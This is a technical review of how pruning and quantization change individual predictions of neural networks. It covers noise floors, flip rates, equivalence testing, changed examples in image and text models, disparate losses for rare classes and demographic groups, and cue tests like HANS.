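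Developers can therefore lower the noise floor by changing how they train a model. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) showed that training a new model on the old one's outputs is equivalent to training it under an explicit limit on churn. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues' pruned BERT matched the original's labels most often after training on the original's outputs.

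### Variation without retraining

Rounding also affects finished models. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave the same 2,400 questions to two models that choose from fixed options, and counted the answers that changed, whether right or wrong:

| What changed between the two runs | Changed answers, 9 billion weights | Changed answers, 27 billion weights |
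|---|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp server | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM server | 0 | 4 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Different serving software | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84–136 |

The larger batch changed 0.33% of answers in the smaller model and 0.62% in the larger one. In a batch, the software pads short inputs to the length of the longest, which alters the arithmetic. Blagojevich and Sunderland consider this the likely cause but didn't test it separately. A count of 0 changes in 2,400 is still compatible with a true rate of change of up to 0.15%.

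The first two rows are for the uncompressed models. Restarting the server changed 20 and 22 answers in one 4-bit version of each model, nearly as many as the mildest 8-bit quantization changed (21 and 25). A developer who compared two 4-bit versions on separate servers could easily mistake the effect of a restart for a difference between the versions.

These figures concern quantization, but *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compares pruning with a similar baseline, using a model with 421 million weights that also chooses between given options. Rerunning the model with other batch sizes or with the questions in another order changed none of 2,294 answers. Deleting six of its layers changed 0.9% of answers on questions like those in its training data and 9.1% on unfamiliar public benchmarks. Both rates are clearly above the baseline, although the familiar questions were synthetic and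 the model was never trained to handle the 800 benchmark questions. Storing the weights in a 16-bit format changed 2.2% of answers on the same 800 questions, so comparing a 16-bit pruned model with a 32-bit dense one would mix the effects of pruning and lower precision.

### Comparisons that isolate pruning

Each comparison between two models includes several possible causes of disagreement:

| Comparison | Possible causes of disagreement |
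|---|---|
| Dense model with itself, after a restart or with another batch size | Rounding |
| Dense model with a dense model trained from another seed | Starting weights, order of the data, rounding |
| Pruned model with its own parent (the dense model it came from) | Removed weights, any later training, rounding |
| Pruned model with a separately trained dense model | All of the above |
| Pruned copies of one parent, made with different seeds or calibration samples | Choice of weights to remove, any later training, rounding |

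Prediction stability measures how closely a pruned model's predictions match its parent's. The amount of change to expect without pruning depends on the method. One-shot pruning involves no further training, so only rounding has to be ruled out. If developers retrain the model after pruning, the extra training may also change some answers. A suitable control is then the dense model trained for the same number of extra steps without pruning.

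Retraining the dense model from another seed gives a baseline for judging how many answers pruning changes. If pruning an ImageNet classifier changes 10% of its predictions and retraining changes 15%, a company that retrains every month anyway could reasonably accept the pruned model. The comparison is a weak defence if the alternative was to keep the existing model, because users would then have seen almost no changes. Pruning and retraining can also change predictions at the same rate but on different inputs, which is why Hooker and colleagues compared groups of 30 dense and 30 pruned models instead of single pairs.

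Repeated runs are also necessary when comparing compression methods. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two 4-bit quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods use sample texts to decide how to round the weights. He drew five samples from the same collection and ran both methods on each one. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 to 4.7 points lower with GPTQ than with AWQ for four samples, but 1.8 points higher for the fifth.

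SparseGPT and Wanda also rely on calibration texts, so a ranking of pruning methods from a single run has the same weakness. Singh's experiment doesn't show how large the effect is for pruning. In Sun and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2 70B, SparseGPT led Wanda by only 0.25 points, a gap that is hard to interpret without repeated calibration samples.

### How closely pruned networks resemble their parents

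In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a pruned network still computes much the same function as its parent. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. For comparison, they separately trained a second dense network of the same type.

One of their tests compares the pixels on which each network's prediction depends. An algorithm repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least, until only the most informative 10% remain, or about 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The researchers did this for 2,000 test images and showed each network the pixels selected for the others. If two networks rely on similar evidence, the pixels that are enough for one should also be enough for the other.

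The pruned networks could make confident predictions from the pixels selected for their parent, but the separately trained network could not. The parent could also classify images from the pixels selected for its pruned versions. This resemblance broke down at 98% sparsity, where the pruned network had also lost accuracy and the pixels selected for it were no longer informative to any other network. Networks pruned by removing single weights generally stayed closer to the parent than those pruned by removing whole filters, the units that detect local patterns.

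In their other test, the researchers added random noise to 1,000 test images, 100 times over, to compare two networks. They measured the share of noisy images that both networks labelled the same, which is prediction stability under noise, and the straight-line distance between the networks' softmax outputs, which also reflects changes in confidence. By both measures, pruned networks were clearly closer to their parent than the separately trained network was, and the resemblance weakened as the researchers removed more weights.

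These results suggest that a pruned and retrained network differs less from its parent than a separately trained network does. That standard is easy to meet, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues' separately trained networks agreed on about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A pruned network can agree with its parent more often than that and still change several per cent of its predictions. The pixel test is stricter, because the separate network failed it despite comparable accuracy, but classifiers don't normally receive images with 90% of their pixels masked. Liebenwein and colleagues' pruned networks resembled their parent but still lost more accuracy than it did on corrupted images.

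### Flips in published results

Singh also measured how much change is not visible in published accuracy scores. He collected 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed language model and its original on one task, using public files that record the result for each question. The models have 1.3 to 405 billion weights. All the compressed versions are quantized, so the data are not direct evidence about pruning.

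| Source of the comparisons | Number | Median flip rate | Median accuracy change (points, either direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' quantized versions of models from around 2023 | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 |
| One company's quantized versions of Llama-3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 |
| All | 1,707 | 12.0% | 2.2 |

The median flip rate was about five times the median accuracy change in both groups. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and 128 of those still had flips. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

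The factor of five depends on the length of the test, so it is not a fixed property of quantization. If 12% of answers flip on a test with 200 questions, and gains and losses are equally likely, the score typically changes by about 1.7 points by chance. On a test with 14,000 questions and the same flip rate, the typical change is only 0.2 points, so the flip rate is about 60 times the net change. Many of Singh's comparisons cover single subjects within MMLU, which have few questions. Exact ties are also more common on short tests, so a developer can't use the 145 ties to predict how many answers will flip when the score stays the same.

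Scoring is another source of variation. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same text raised a model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. A comparison of dense and pruned models should therefore use the same scoring rules as well as the same questions.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose a pruned model loses six right answers and gains two on a 100-question benchmark, so its accuracy falls by four percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, calculates the probability that eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as six to two. That probability is 29%, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 0.6. The benchmark was too short to rule out serious damage, and a shorter one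 would have been even less likely to detect any.

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test requires evidence that any difference in accuracy is too small to matter. The developer first chooses a margin m, the largest accuracy difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests must then rule out a loss of m or more and a gain of m or more, which they do if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. In the example, the interval extends far beyond a margin of two points, so the developer can't claim equivalence.

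Singh examined 16 published claims that compression had left quality practically unchanged, including claims for SparseGPT and Wanda. None stated such a margin in advance, and none came with the question-by-question results needed to check it. Eleven of the claims included enough information to judge whether their tests were long enough. By his estimate of their flip rates, 10 had enough questions for a two-point margin, and the other was borderline.

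### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on the flip rate d and the margin m:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

Each question contributes −1 to the accuracy difference if a right answer is lost, +1 if one is gained and 0 otherwise. If gains and losses are equally likely, the variance of this contribution is d, and the standard error of the average over n questions is √(d/n). The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly passing a model to 5%, and the 0.842 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of succeeding when the true difference is zero. Setting m equal to 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

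With a flip rate of 7.2% and a margin of two points, the test needs 1,113 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number:

| Flip rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (median for GPQA, difficult science questions) | 2,993 | 749 | 333 |
| 7.2% | 4,452 | 1,113 | 495 |
| 14.0% (median for MMLU) | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs fewer questions, because fewer of its answers flipped. Both flip rates come from quantized models, so a developer should measure the pruned model's flip rate before planning a test.

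The formula underestimates how many questions are needed, for two reasons. It gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both must succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time with 1,113 questions. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,540 questions. The formula also assumes that pruning has no effect on accuracy. If the true loss is one point, only one point of the margin remains, and the test needs about four times as many questions.

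### Equivalent accuracy with unstable predictions

The earlier example with 1,000 questions and 72 flips would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin. Gains and losses happened to balance exactly, so the observed accuracy difference was zero, with a 90% interval of ±1.4 points. That balance let the model pass with slightly fewer than the planned 1,113 questions. If the 72 flips had been 40 losses and 32 gains, the interval would have reached −2.2 points and the model would have failed.

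Yet 108 of the 1,000 predictions changed. The equivalence test doesn't limit that number, because it concerns only the difference between gains and losses. A model with a higher flip rate can still pass, but the test needs more questions. With 40% flips, for instance, the formula gives about 6,200 questions, fewer than half of those in MMLU.

To claim that predictions are stable, a developer needs to set a separate limit on the share that change. If 108 of 1,000 predictions change, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that share is about 12.4%. The developer could then claim that pruning changes at most 13% of predictions on such questions, but not at most 10%.

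## Which inputs are affected

Pruning changes the answers to some inputs far more often than to others. Researchers most consistently find that the changes fall on inputs that were already difficult for the dense model, often because the correct answer is unclear. Some researchers also report that rare classes and minority groups lose the most accuracy, but this depends on the pruning method, the training and how they measure the drop in accuracy.

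### Classes that lose more than the average

If pruning lowers ImageNet accuracy by four percentage points, each of the 1,000 classes might lose about four points, or a few classes might lose far more. To find out which happens, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 dense networks and 30 more at each sparsity, all from random starting weights. They pruned the sparse networks by gradually removing the smallest weights during training.

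For each network and class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class. If a class falls from 80% to 76% while overall accuracy falls by four points, this difference stays the same. If the class falls to 68%, it has lost eight points more than the average. Welch's t-test then compares the 30 differences from the dense networks with the 30 from the pruned ones:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/30 + s₂²/30)

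Here m₁ and m₂ are the two means, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The researchers counted a class as disproportionately affected if chance alone would produce a shift that large at most 5% of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of pruning identified exemplars (PIEs), the images whose most common prediction changed.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | PIEs |
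|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights (float16) | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |

At 90% sparsity, 637 ImageNet classes shifted significantly. Some gained relative to the average, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Class rarity is unlikely to be the main reason, because most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training images.

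Testing 1,000 classes separately at a 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 of them by chance, even if compression had no effect on any class. The lowest counts, 58 classes for float16 and 68 for 30% sparsity, are barely above that number, so they are little evidence of an effect.

Hooker and colleagues also conclude that quantization does damage less unevenly than pruning, but they compare 8-bit networks with networks pruned to 90% sparsity, whose accuracy is almost four points lower. The networks at 30% sparsity have the same accuracy as the fixed-point 8-bit ones and fewer affected classes (68 versus 119).

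### Images whose usual answer changes

Hooker and colleagues find PIEs by comparing the modal label of 30 dense networks with that of 30 pruned networks. The modal label is the class that a group predicts most often for an image. Suppose 18 dense networks classify a picture as a canoe and 12 as a paddle, while 13 pruned networks choose canoe and 17 choose paddle. The picture is a PIE because the modal label has changed from canoe to paddle, even though only five more pruned networks than dense networks chose paddle.

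Because the definition doesn't use the correct answer, a PIE can be a new error, a corrected error or a change from one wrong answer to another. A PIE differs from a changed prediction in the sense used in earlier sections, because these networks were sparse before their training ended and so have no fully trained dense parent to compare them with.

At 90% sparsity, 5,136 of the 50,000 test images (10.3%) were PIEs. The dense networks classified 39.8% of these images correctly, compared with 81.2% of the others. This agrees with the earlier finding that answers with small margins change first.

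### How many of these changes pruning caused

Converting weights to float16 hardly affects a network, and here it lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points. Yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than pruning at 30% sparsity. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate group of networks for each compression method and quantized them afterwards. The float16 group therefore differs from the dense group in its random seeds as well as its precision, so its PIEs probably reflect mostly the noise floor.

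Majority votes among 30 networks reduce this noise but can't remove it. Suppose each training run has a 52% chance of producing a network that labels a certain picture a canoe and a 48% chance of producing one that labels it a paddle. Two groups of 30 such networks will have different modal labels nearly half the time, even if neither group is compressed. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the modal labels will almost never differ.

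Because the noise floor is about 2,000 images, the PIEs at 30% and 50% sparsity are not evidence that pruning changed anything. At 90% sparsity there are 5,136 PIEs. About 2,000 of them could have appeared without pruning, which leaves about 3,100 images, or 6% of the test set. This estimate is rough. Comparing two groups of dense networks would have given a better one, but Hooker and colleagues don't report that comparison.

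Their accuracy figures fit this reading. Dense networks correctly classified only 26% of the PIEs found at 10% sparsity, compared with 40% of those found at 90% sparsity. At low sparsity, most PIEs are probably images on which the dense networks already disagree, while heavier pruning also changes predictions on somewhat easier images.

The noise floor varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, pruning produced 114 PIEs at 30% sparsity, 137 at 70% and 216 at 90%, out of 10,000 test images. Much of this may be noise. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, which the networks sorted into blond and non-blond. On this dataset, two 8-bit versions produced 404 and 414 PIEs, while pruning produced 555 at 30% sparsity and 3,229 at 90%. Noise therefore explains much less of the CelebA result at high sparsity.

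Hooker and colleagues state that the 3,229 PIEs are 16.17% of the CelebA test images, but this can't be right. Accuracy on the PIEs was only about 50%, so overall accuracy could not have exceeded 92% even if every other image had been classified correctly. Overall accuracy was in fact about 94%. The PIEs may have been counted across more images than the test set contains.

### What the changed images look like

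Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 ImageNet pictures, a balanced mix of PIEs and other images. The volunteers didn't know which were which.

| Description | PIEs (%) | Other images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or too little information to reach it | 20.05 | 8.90 |
| Several objects | 59.15 | 39.53 |
| Classes that are hard to tell apart | 43.55 | 8.90 |
| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon or sculpture | 5.76 | 3.43 |
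| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.72 | 14.37 |

The largest difference is in fine-grained classification, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Image corruption made no difference, although Hooker and colleagues list it among the features that are more common in PIEs. (Pruned networks do lose more accuracy than dense ones when researchers add noise or blur to the images, but that is a different test.)

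These descriptions suggest that pruning does not always make predictions worse on the images it affects. Suppose a picture labelled "canoe" shows a canoe and a paddle. If pruning changes the prediction from canoe to paddle, the benchmark counts an error, although both answers name something in the picture. If the official label is wrong, a change counted as an error can be an improvement. A change from one species of crab to another is more likely to be a real mistake, and how much it matters depends on whether users need to know the species.

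A changed answer harms a user if it replaces an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one. The volunteers described the images but didn't judge whether the pruned networks' answers were worse, so the number of harmful changes is unknown. A developer could find out by asking people to judge both answers without telling them which model gave each one.

### PIEs in text

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) looked for PIEs in text, using BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. They used four datasets: IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative), SNLI (pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the first supports or contradicts the second), Reuters (news articles in 23 categories) and AAPD (documents in 54 categories). They tried eight pruning methods at five sparsities and trained 30 versions of every combination,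 9,840 runs in total.

The table gives the percentage of test texts that were PIEs under the pruning method that generally lost the least accuracy. This method removes weights in rounds, retrains the network after each round, and scores each weight by its value times its accumulated gradient on 100 training texts.

| Dataset and model | 20% sparsity | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
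| IMDB, BERT | 4 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| SNLI, BERT | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| Reuters, BERT | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 32 |
| Reuters, BiLSTM | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| AAPD, BERT | 29 | 37 | 45 | 51 | 63 |
| AAPD, BiLSTM | 41 | 40 | 37 | 28 | 59 |

The AAPD figures are high partly because a document can belong to several categories, and a changed prediction for any one of them makes the document a PIE. Pruning usually changed more answers in BERT than in the BiLSTM, especially at high sparsity. BERT also lost more accuracy.

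The BiLSTM figures for IMDB, SNLI and Reuters hardly change between 20% and 90% sparsity, and those for AAPD fall. If removing weights were the main cause, the figures should rise with sparsity. The extra training after each pruning round is a plausible alternative cause, since it sometimes made the pruned BiLSTM more accurate than the dense one.

Cruder methods produced many more PIEs. When Tropeano and colleagues removed random weights from BERT before training it on SNLI, 26% of the sentence pairs were PIEs at 50% sparsity and 66% at 90%. SNLI has three classes, so 66% is about what one would expect if the pruned models gave every pair the same answer.

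Two of their SNLI examples show that pruned models can be right or wrong on a PIE. In the first, the premise describes seven people in rafting gear, and the hypothesis is "Seven men and women are in a yellow boat". The correct label is "neutral", because the premise mentions neither a yellow boat nor the sex of the rafters. The pruned models got this right, while the dense models usually got it wrong. In the second, a woman is painting a mural of a woman's face, so it follows that a woman is painting, but the pruned models wrongly predicted a contradiction.

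PIEs tended to be longer texts with more difficult words. They were also common among the training texts that the researchers call most influential, of which up to 80–100% were PIEs for BERT and up to 70% for the BiLSTM. From this, Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning harms the data that matter most. Their measure of influence is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label during training:

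EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes and p = (0.9, 0.1), the distance is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.27 if the second is. A high score therefore means that the model was confidently wrong early in training, which also happens when the label itself is wrong. The result confirms that PIEs are difficult, but it is weaker evidence that they are valuable.

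Rare categories did not have a larger share of PIEs. On Reuters and AAPD, PIEs occurred in every category, roughly in proportion to the number of texts, except in the most common categories. This result is based on changed answers rather than lost accuracy, so it does not show whether the changes in rare categories were more often for the worse.

### Why a small group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation for unequal losses. They work with the training loss, a number that is low when the model gives high probability to the correct answers. Let θ be the weights of the dense model and θ̄ those of the pruned model, with zeros in place of the removed weights. The increase in loss for group a then satisfies

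R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · d + ½ · λ_a · d² + a remainder of order d³

where d = ‖θ̄ − θ‖ is the distance that pruning moves the weights. This distance is the same for every group, so any difference in the first two terms comes from the other quantities:

- ‖g_a‖, the gradient norm, is the steepness of the group's loss at the dense model's weights.
- λ_a is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the slope itself can change as the weights move.

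Training brings the slope of the average loss close to zero, but the slopes of individual groups can still cancel each other out. Suppose a majority makes up 90% of the data and a minority 10%. At the end of training,

0.9 · g_majority + 0.1 · g_minority = 0

so the minority's gradient is nine times as long and points in the opposite direction. Now let the gradient norms be 0.02 and 0.18, and let pruning move the weights by a distance of 1 in the direction that raises the minority's loss fastest. To a first approximation, the minority's loss rises by 0.18 and the majority's falls by 0.02. The average changes by 0.1 × 0.18 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0, which hides the minority's loss completely.

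The second term can increase the loss further. If λ is 0.1 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, this term adds at most 0.05 to the majority's loss and 0.25 to the minority's. In this example, the first two terms of the bound total 0.07 for the majority and 0.43 for the minority.

Average accuracy can hide a loss in the same way. These figures are also invented:

| | Majority (900 inputs) | Minority (100 inputs) | All |
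|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, dense | 828 (92%) | 70 (70%) | 898 (89.8%) |
| Right answers, pruned | 837 (93%) | 58 (58%) | 895 (89.5%) |

Overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points, while the minority loses 12.

A group's exposure to pruning depends on more than its size. Tran and colleagues show that a group's gradient norm tends to be larger when the model makes larger errors on it. They also show that, with two classes, λ_a depends partly on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This product is largest when the model gives both classes equal probability, so a group whose inputs lie near the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other, is more exposed to pruning. For an individual input, being near the boundary means having a small margin.

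The formula gives an upper limit on how much a group can lose but doesn't predict the actual loss, so a group with a higher limit may still lose less. The formula is most informative when pruning moves the weights only slightly, because the remainder grows with the cube of the distance they move, and removing 90% of the weights may not be a small move.

In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 that classifies faces from the UTKFace dataset by ethnicity. The largest group, "White", made up 42% of the data and had a small gradient norm. Its accuracy stayed stable or even rose as they removed more weights. The smallest group, "Others", made up 7%, had a larger gradient norm and lost accuracy sharply. Because ethnicity defines the groups and is also what the model predicts, the experiment shows that pruning harmed recognition of a rare class, but not that a pruned model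 does other tasks less well for members of a minority.

### Equalising the losses

The theory suggests training the model so that all groups have similar gradient norms and Hessians. Computing these at every step takes more than ten times as long, so Tran and colleagues use a simpler condition, which requires every group to have the same loss as the whole dataset:

minimise J(θ; D) subject to J(θ; D_a) = J(θ; D) for every group a

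J is the average loss, D is the whole dataset and D_a is the data for group a. During training, the software adds a penalty for each group whose loss differs from the average and keeps adjusting the penalty weights. Developers can apply the method before pruning, after pruning or both.

In one test, a small network classified UTKFace pictures by ethnicity, and the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst age groups:

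| | 30% sparsity | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary pruning | 54.6% | 54.5% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Accuracy, losses equalised after pruning | 53.8% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Gap, ordinary pruning | 17.9 points | 18.6 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
| Gap, losses equalised after pruning | 17.2 points | 16.1 | 16.3 | 5.0 |

At 90% sparsity, the method cut the gap from 13.4 points to 5.0 but lowered overall accuracy by 8.7 points. At lower sparsities it made little difference, and at 70% the gap was slightly wider. The results for ordinary pruning are also inconsistent with the theory, since the gap was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 30%. Tran and colleagues report that the gap narrowed more consistently in their tests on larger networks, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary pruning.

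### Rare diseases in medical images

Rare classes matter especially in medicine, where an uncommon condition may be the one a doctor most needs to find. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on two datasets whose classes differ greatly in size. One has chest X-rays with 20 labels, ranging from "no finding" (44,625 training images) to pneumomediastinum, air in the central chest cavity (88 images). The other has photographs of eight kinds of skin lesion, ranging from ordinary moles (10,944 training images) to dermatofibroma, a benign growth (203 images).

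They pruned two image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, with four methods at sparsities from 0 to 95% in five-point steps, using three random seeds. For each class they recorded average precision, the ranking measure used earlier for the horse photographs. They found the lowest sparsity at which each class had lost at least 20% of its original average precision.

Common classes generally reached this point later than rare ones, and at 95% sparsity the rare classes had usually lost a larger share of their average precision. The pattern appeared with all four methods, both networks and both datasets, although some classes didn't follow it. Khalid and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that a network learns many overlapping features for a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so pruning is more likely to remove a feature needed to recognise the rare one.

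The results are less clear on how much the pruning method matters. SNIP, which keeps the weights with the greatest effect on the training loss, best preserved performance on rare classes and sometimes improved it at low or moderate sparsity. Magnitude pruning did well at low sparsity, but its performance collapsed at high sparsity. Random pruning did badly at all but the lowest sparsity levels. However, the researchers trained the SNIP networks on the medical images after pruning and gave the magnitude and random networks no further training, so SNIP's advantage may come partly from that training.

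The 20% threshold may also make rare classes look more fragile. A class with an average precision of 0.05 reaches it by falling to 0.04, whereas a class at 0.80 must fall to 0.64. Rare classes usually start with lower average precision, and their scores vary more by chance because they have few test images. The rarest class in the X-ray test set had 55 images, compared with 8,015 for "no finding".

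### Demographic groups in CelebA

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of people within one task, classifying CelebA portraits as blond or not. Blond women make up 14% of the training set and blond men 0.85%. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table gives error rates in per cent before and after pruning. A false positive is a non-blond person classified as blond, and a false negative is a blond person classified as not blond.

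| Group | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30 → 6.61 | 2.73 → 3.08 | 22.03 → 29.57 |
| Men | 2.37 → 2.95 | 0.93 → 1.39 | 62.65 → 67.92 |
| Women | 7.15 → 8.92 | 4.12 → 4.39 | 19.09 → 26.78 |
| Young | 5.17 → 6.23 | 2.59 → 2.67 | 21.35 → 28.57 |
| Not young | 5.73 → 7.78 | 3.18 → 4.32 | 24.47 → 33.13 |
| Men, not young | 2.50 → 3.73 | 1.12 → 2.25 | 66.87 → 71.53 |

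Pruning raised the false-positive rate for blond hair slightly, by 0.46 percentage points for men and 0.27 for women. Hooker and colleagues emphasise the relative increases, which were 50% for men and 6% for women. They link this difference to the scarcity of blond men and conclude that pruning preserves overall accuracy by making more errors on rare groups. But false positives for men occur on non-blond men, who are common in the data.

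Errors on blond men appear in the false-negative column. Whether pruning affected blond men or blond women more depends on the measure. The false-negative rate rose more for women, by 7.7 percentage points compared with 5.3 for men. However, the dense models had recognised only 37% of blond men, compared with 81% of blond women, and pruning removed a larger share of those correct answers for men (about 14%) than for women (about 10%). Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

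Total errors rose more for people not labelled young than for those labelled young, in both absolute terms (2.1 points against 1.1) and relative terms (36% against 21%). Both kinds of error increased more for the older group.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that pruning to 90% sparsity need not add much bias. They trained ResNet-18 networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes, such as blond hair, a big nose or a necktie, at once. The networks' average accuracy rose from 90.4% when dense to 91.0% at 90% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%.

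Their main measure is bias amplification, which shows whether a model exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group:

bias amplification = the group's share of positive predictions − its share of true positives

If women are 80% of the people wearing earrings and 88% of the people the model classifies as wearing them, bias amplification is 0.08. Bias amplification rose only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more steeply above 95%.

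Dense networks trained on a single attribute had much higher bias amplification with respect to sex than those trained on several attributes jointly. For "oval face", the values were 0.15 and 0.04. Pruning barely changed bias amplification in the single-attribute networks, so a developer who looked only at the change would have missed the larger bias those networks had before pruning.

Several differences could explain why the two CelebA studies disagree. Iofinova and colleagues trained for longer and ranked weights across the whole network, while Hooker and colleagues pruned each layer to the same sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues credit these choices for their better accuracy. The studies also used different measures of bias. If a model misses more blond men and more blond women in the same proportion, its error rate rises in both groups but its bias amplification stays the same.

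The two studies agree more closely on which individual images change. Iofinova and colleagues identified PIEs by comparing five dense and five pruned networks. The dense networks were uncertain about an unusually large share of these images, giving probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. A developer can therefore use the dense model's uncertainty to find many of the vulnerable images, without training groups of networks for comparison.

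In networks pruned to 99.5% sparsity, replacing the predictions with correct labels for the 5% of images about which the dense model was least certain lowered average bias amplification by 23%, and doing so for 10% of images lowered it by 35%. Using the dense model's answers instead of correct labels also lowered it substantially. Stored answers work only for images the developer has seen in advance, so a person or the dense model would have to classify new ones.

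## Removing the suspected cue to test a correct answer

A pruned model can give the same correct answer as the dense model but use different evidence to reach it. If the dense model recognises a horse by its shape and the pruned model recognises it by a copyright tag, both predict "horse" and the input counts as stable. Researchers test for this by changing the input so that the suspected cue no longer leads to the right answer, then checking whether the model still answers correctly.

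### How cue tests work

A researcher can test whether a model relies on a cue by removing it from an image the model classifies correctly, or by adding it to an image of something else. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the Fisher-vector classifier, erasing the tag from a horse photograph and pasting it onto a sports car. The sports car gave the clearer result, because erasing part of a picture can make it harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the tag. The model is unlikely to have classified the sports car as a horse unless it was using the tag.

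To compare a dense and a pruned model, the researcher measures how much accuracy each loses when the cue disappears. These figures are invented:

| | With the cue | Without the cue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Pruned model | 89% | 69% | 20 points |

The two models seem almost equally good when the cue is present. When it is removed, the dense model loses 8 points, though some of that loss may come from damage done by the editing. The pruned model loses 12 points more than the dense model. This doesn't prove that the pruned model relies more on the cue, because inputs without the cue may be harder, and a weaker model would lose more on any hard inputs.

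### Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap

The best-known cue test for language is HANS, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced for models trained on MNLI. These models predict whether a premise entails a hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is.

The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". Both premises contain all the words of the hypothesis, so a model that only checks for shared words predicts entailment for both and is correct only for the first.

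HANS covers three such rules of thumb:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words, as in the example above.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. This rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

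A model can easily learn these rules from MNLI. The MNLI training data contain 2,158 pairs that fit the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of these pairs. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those by learning a second shortcut for the word "not".

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from sentence templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. To keep the pairs from being difficult for other reasons, they chose verbs that occur in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI, and nouns that could plausibly perform or undergo every action.

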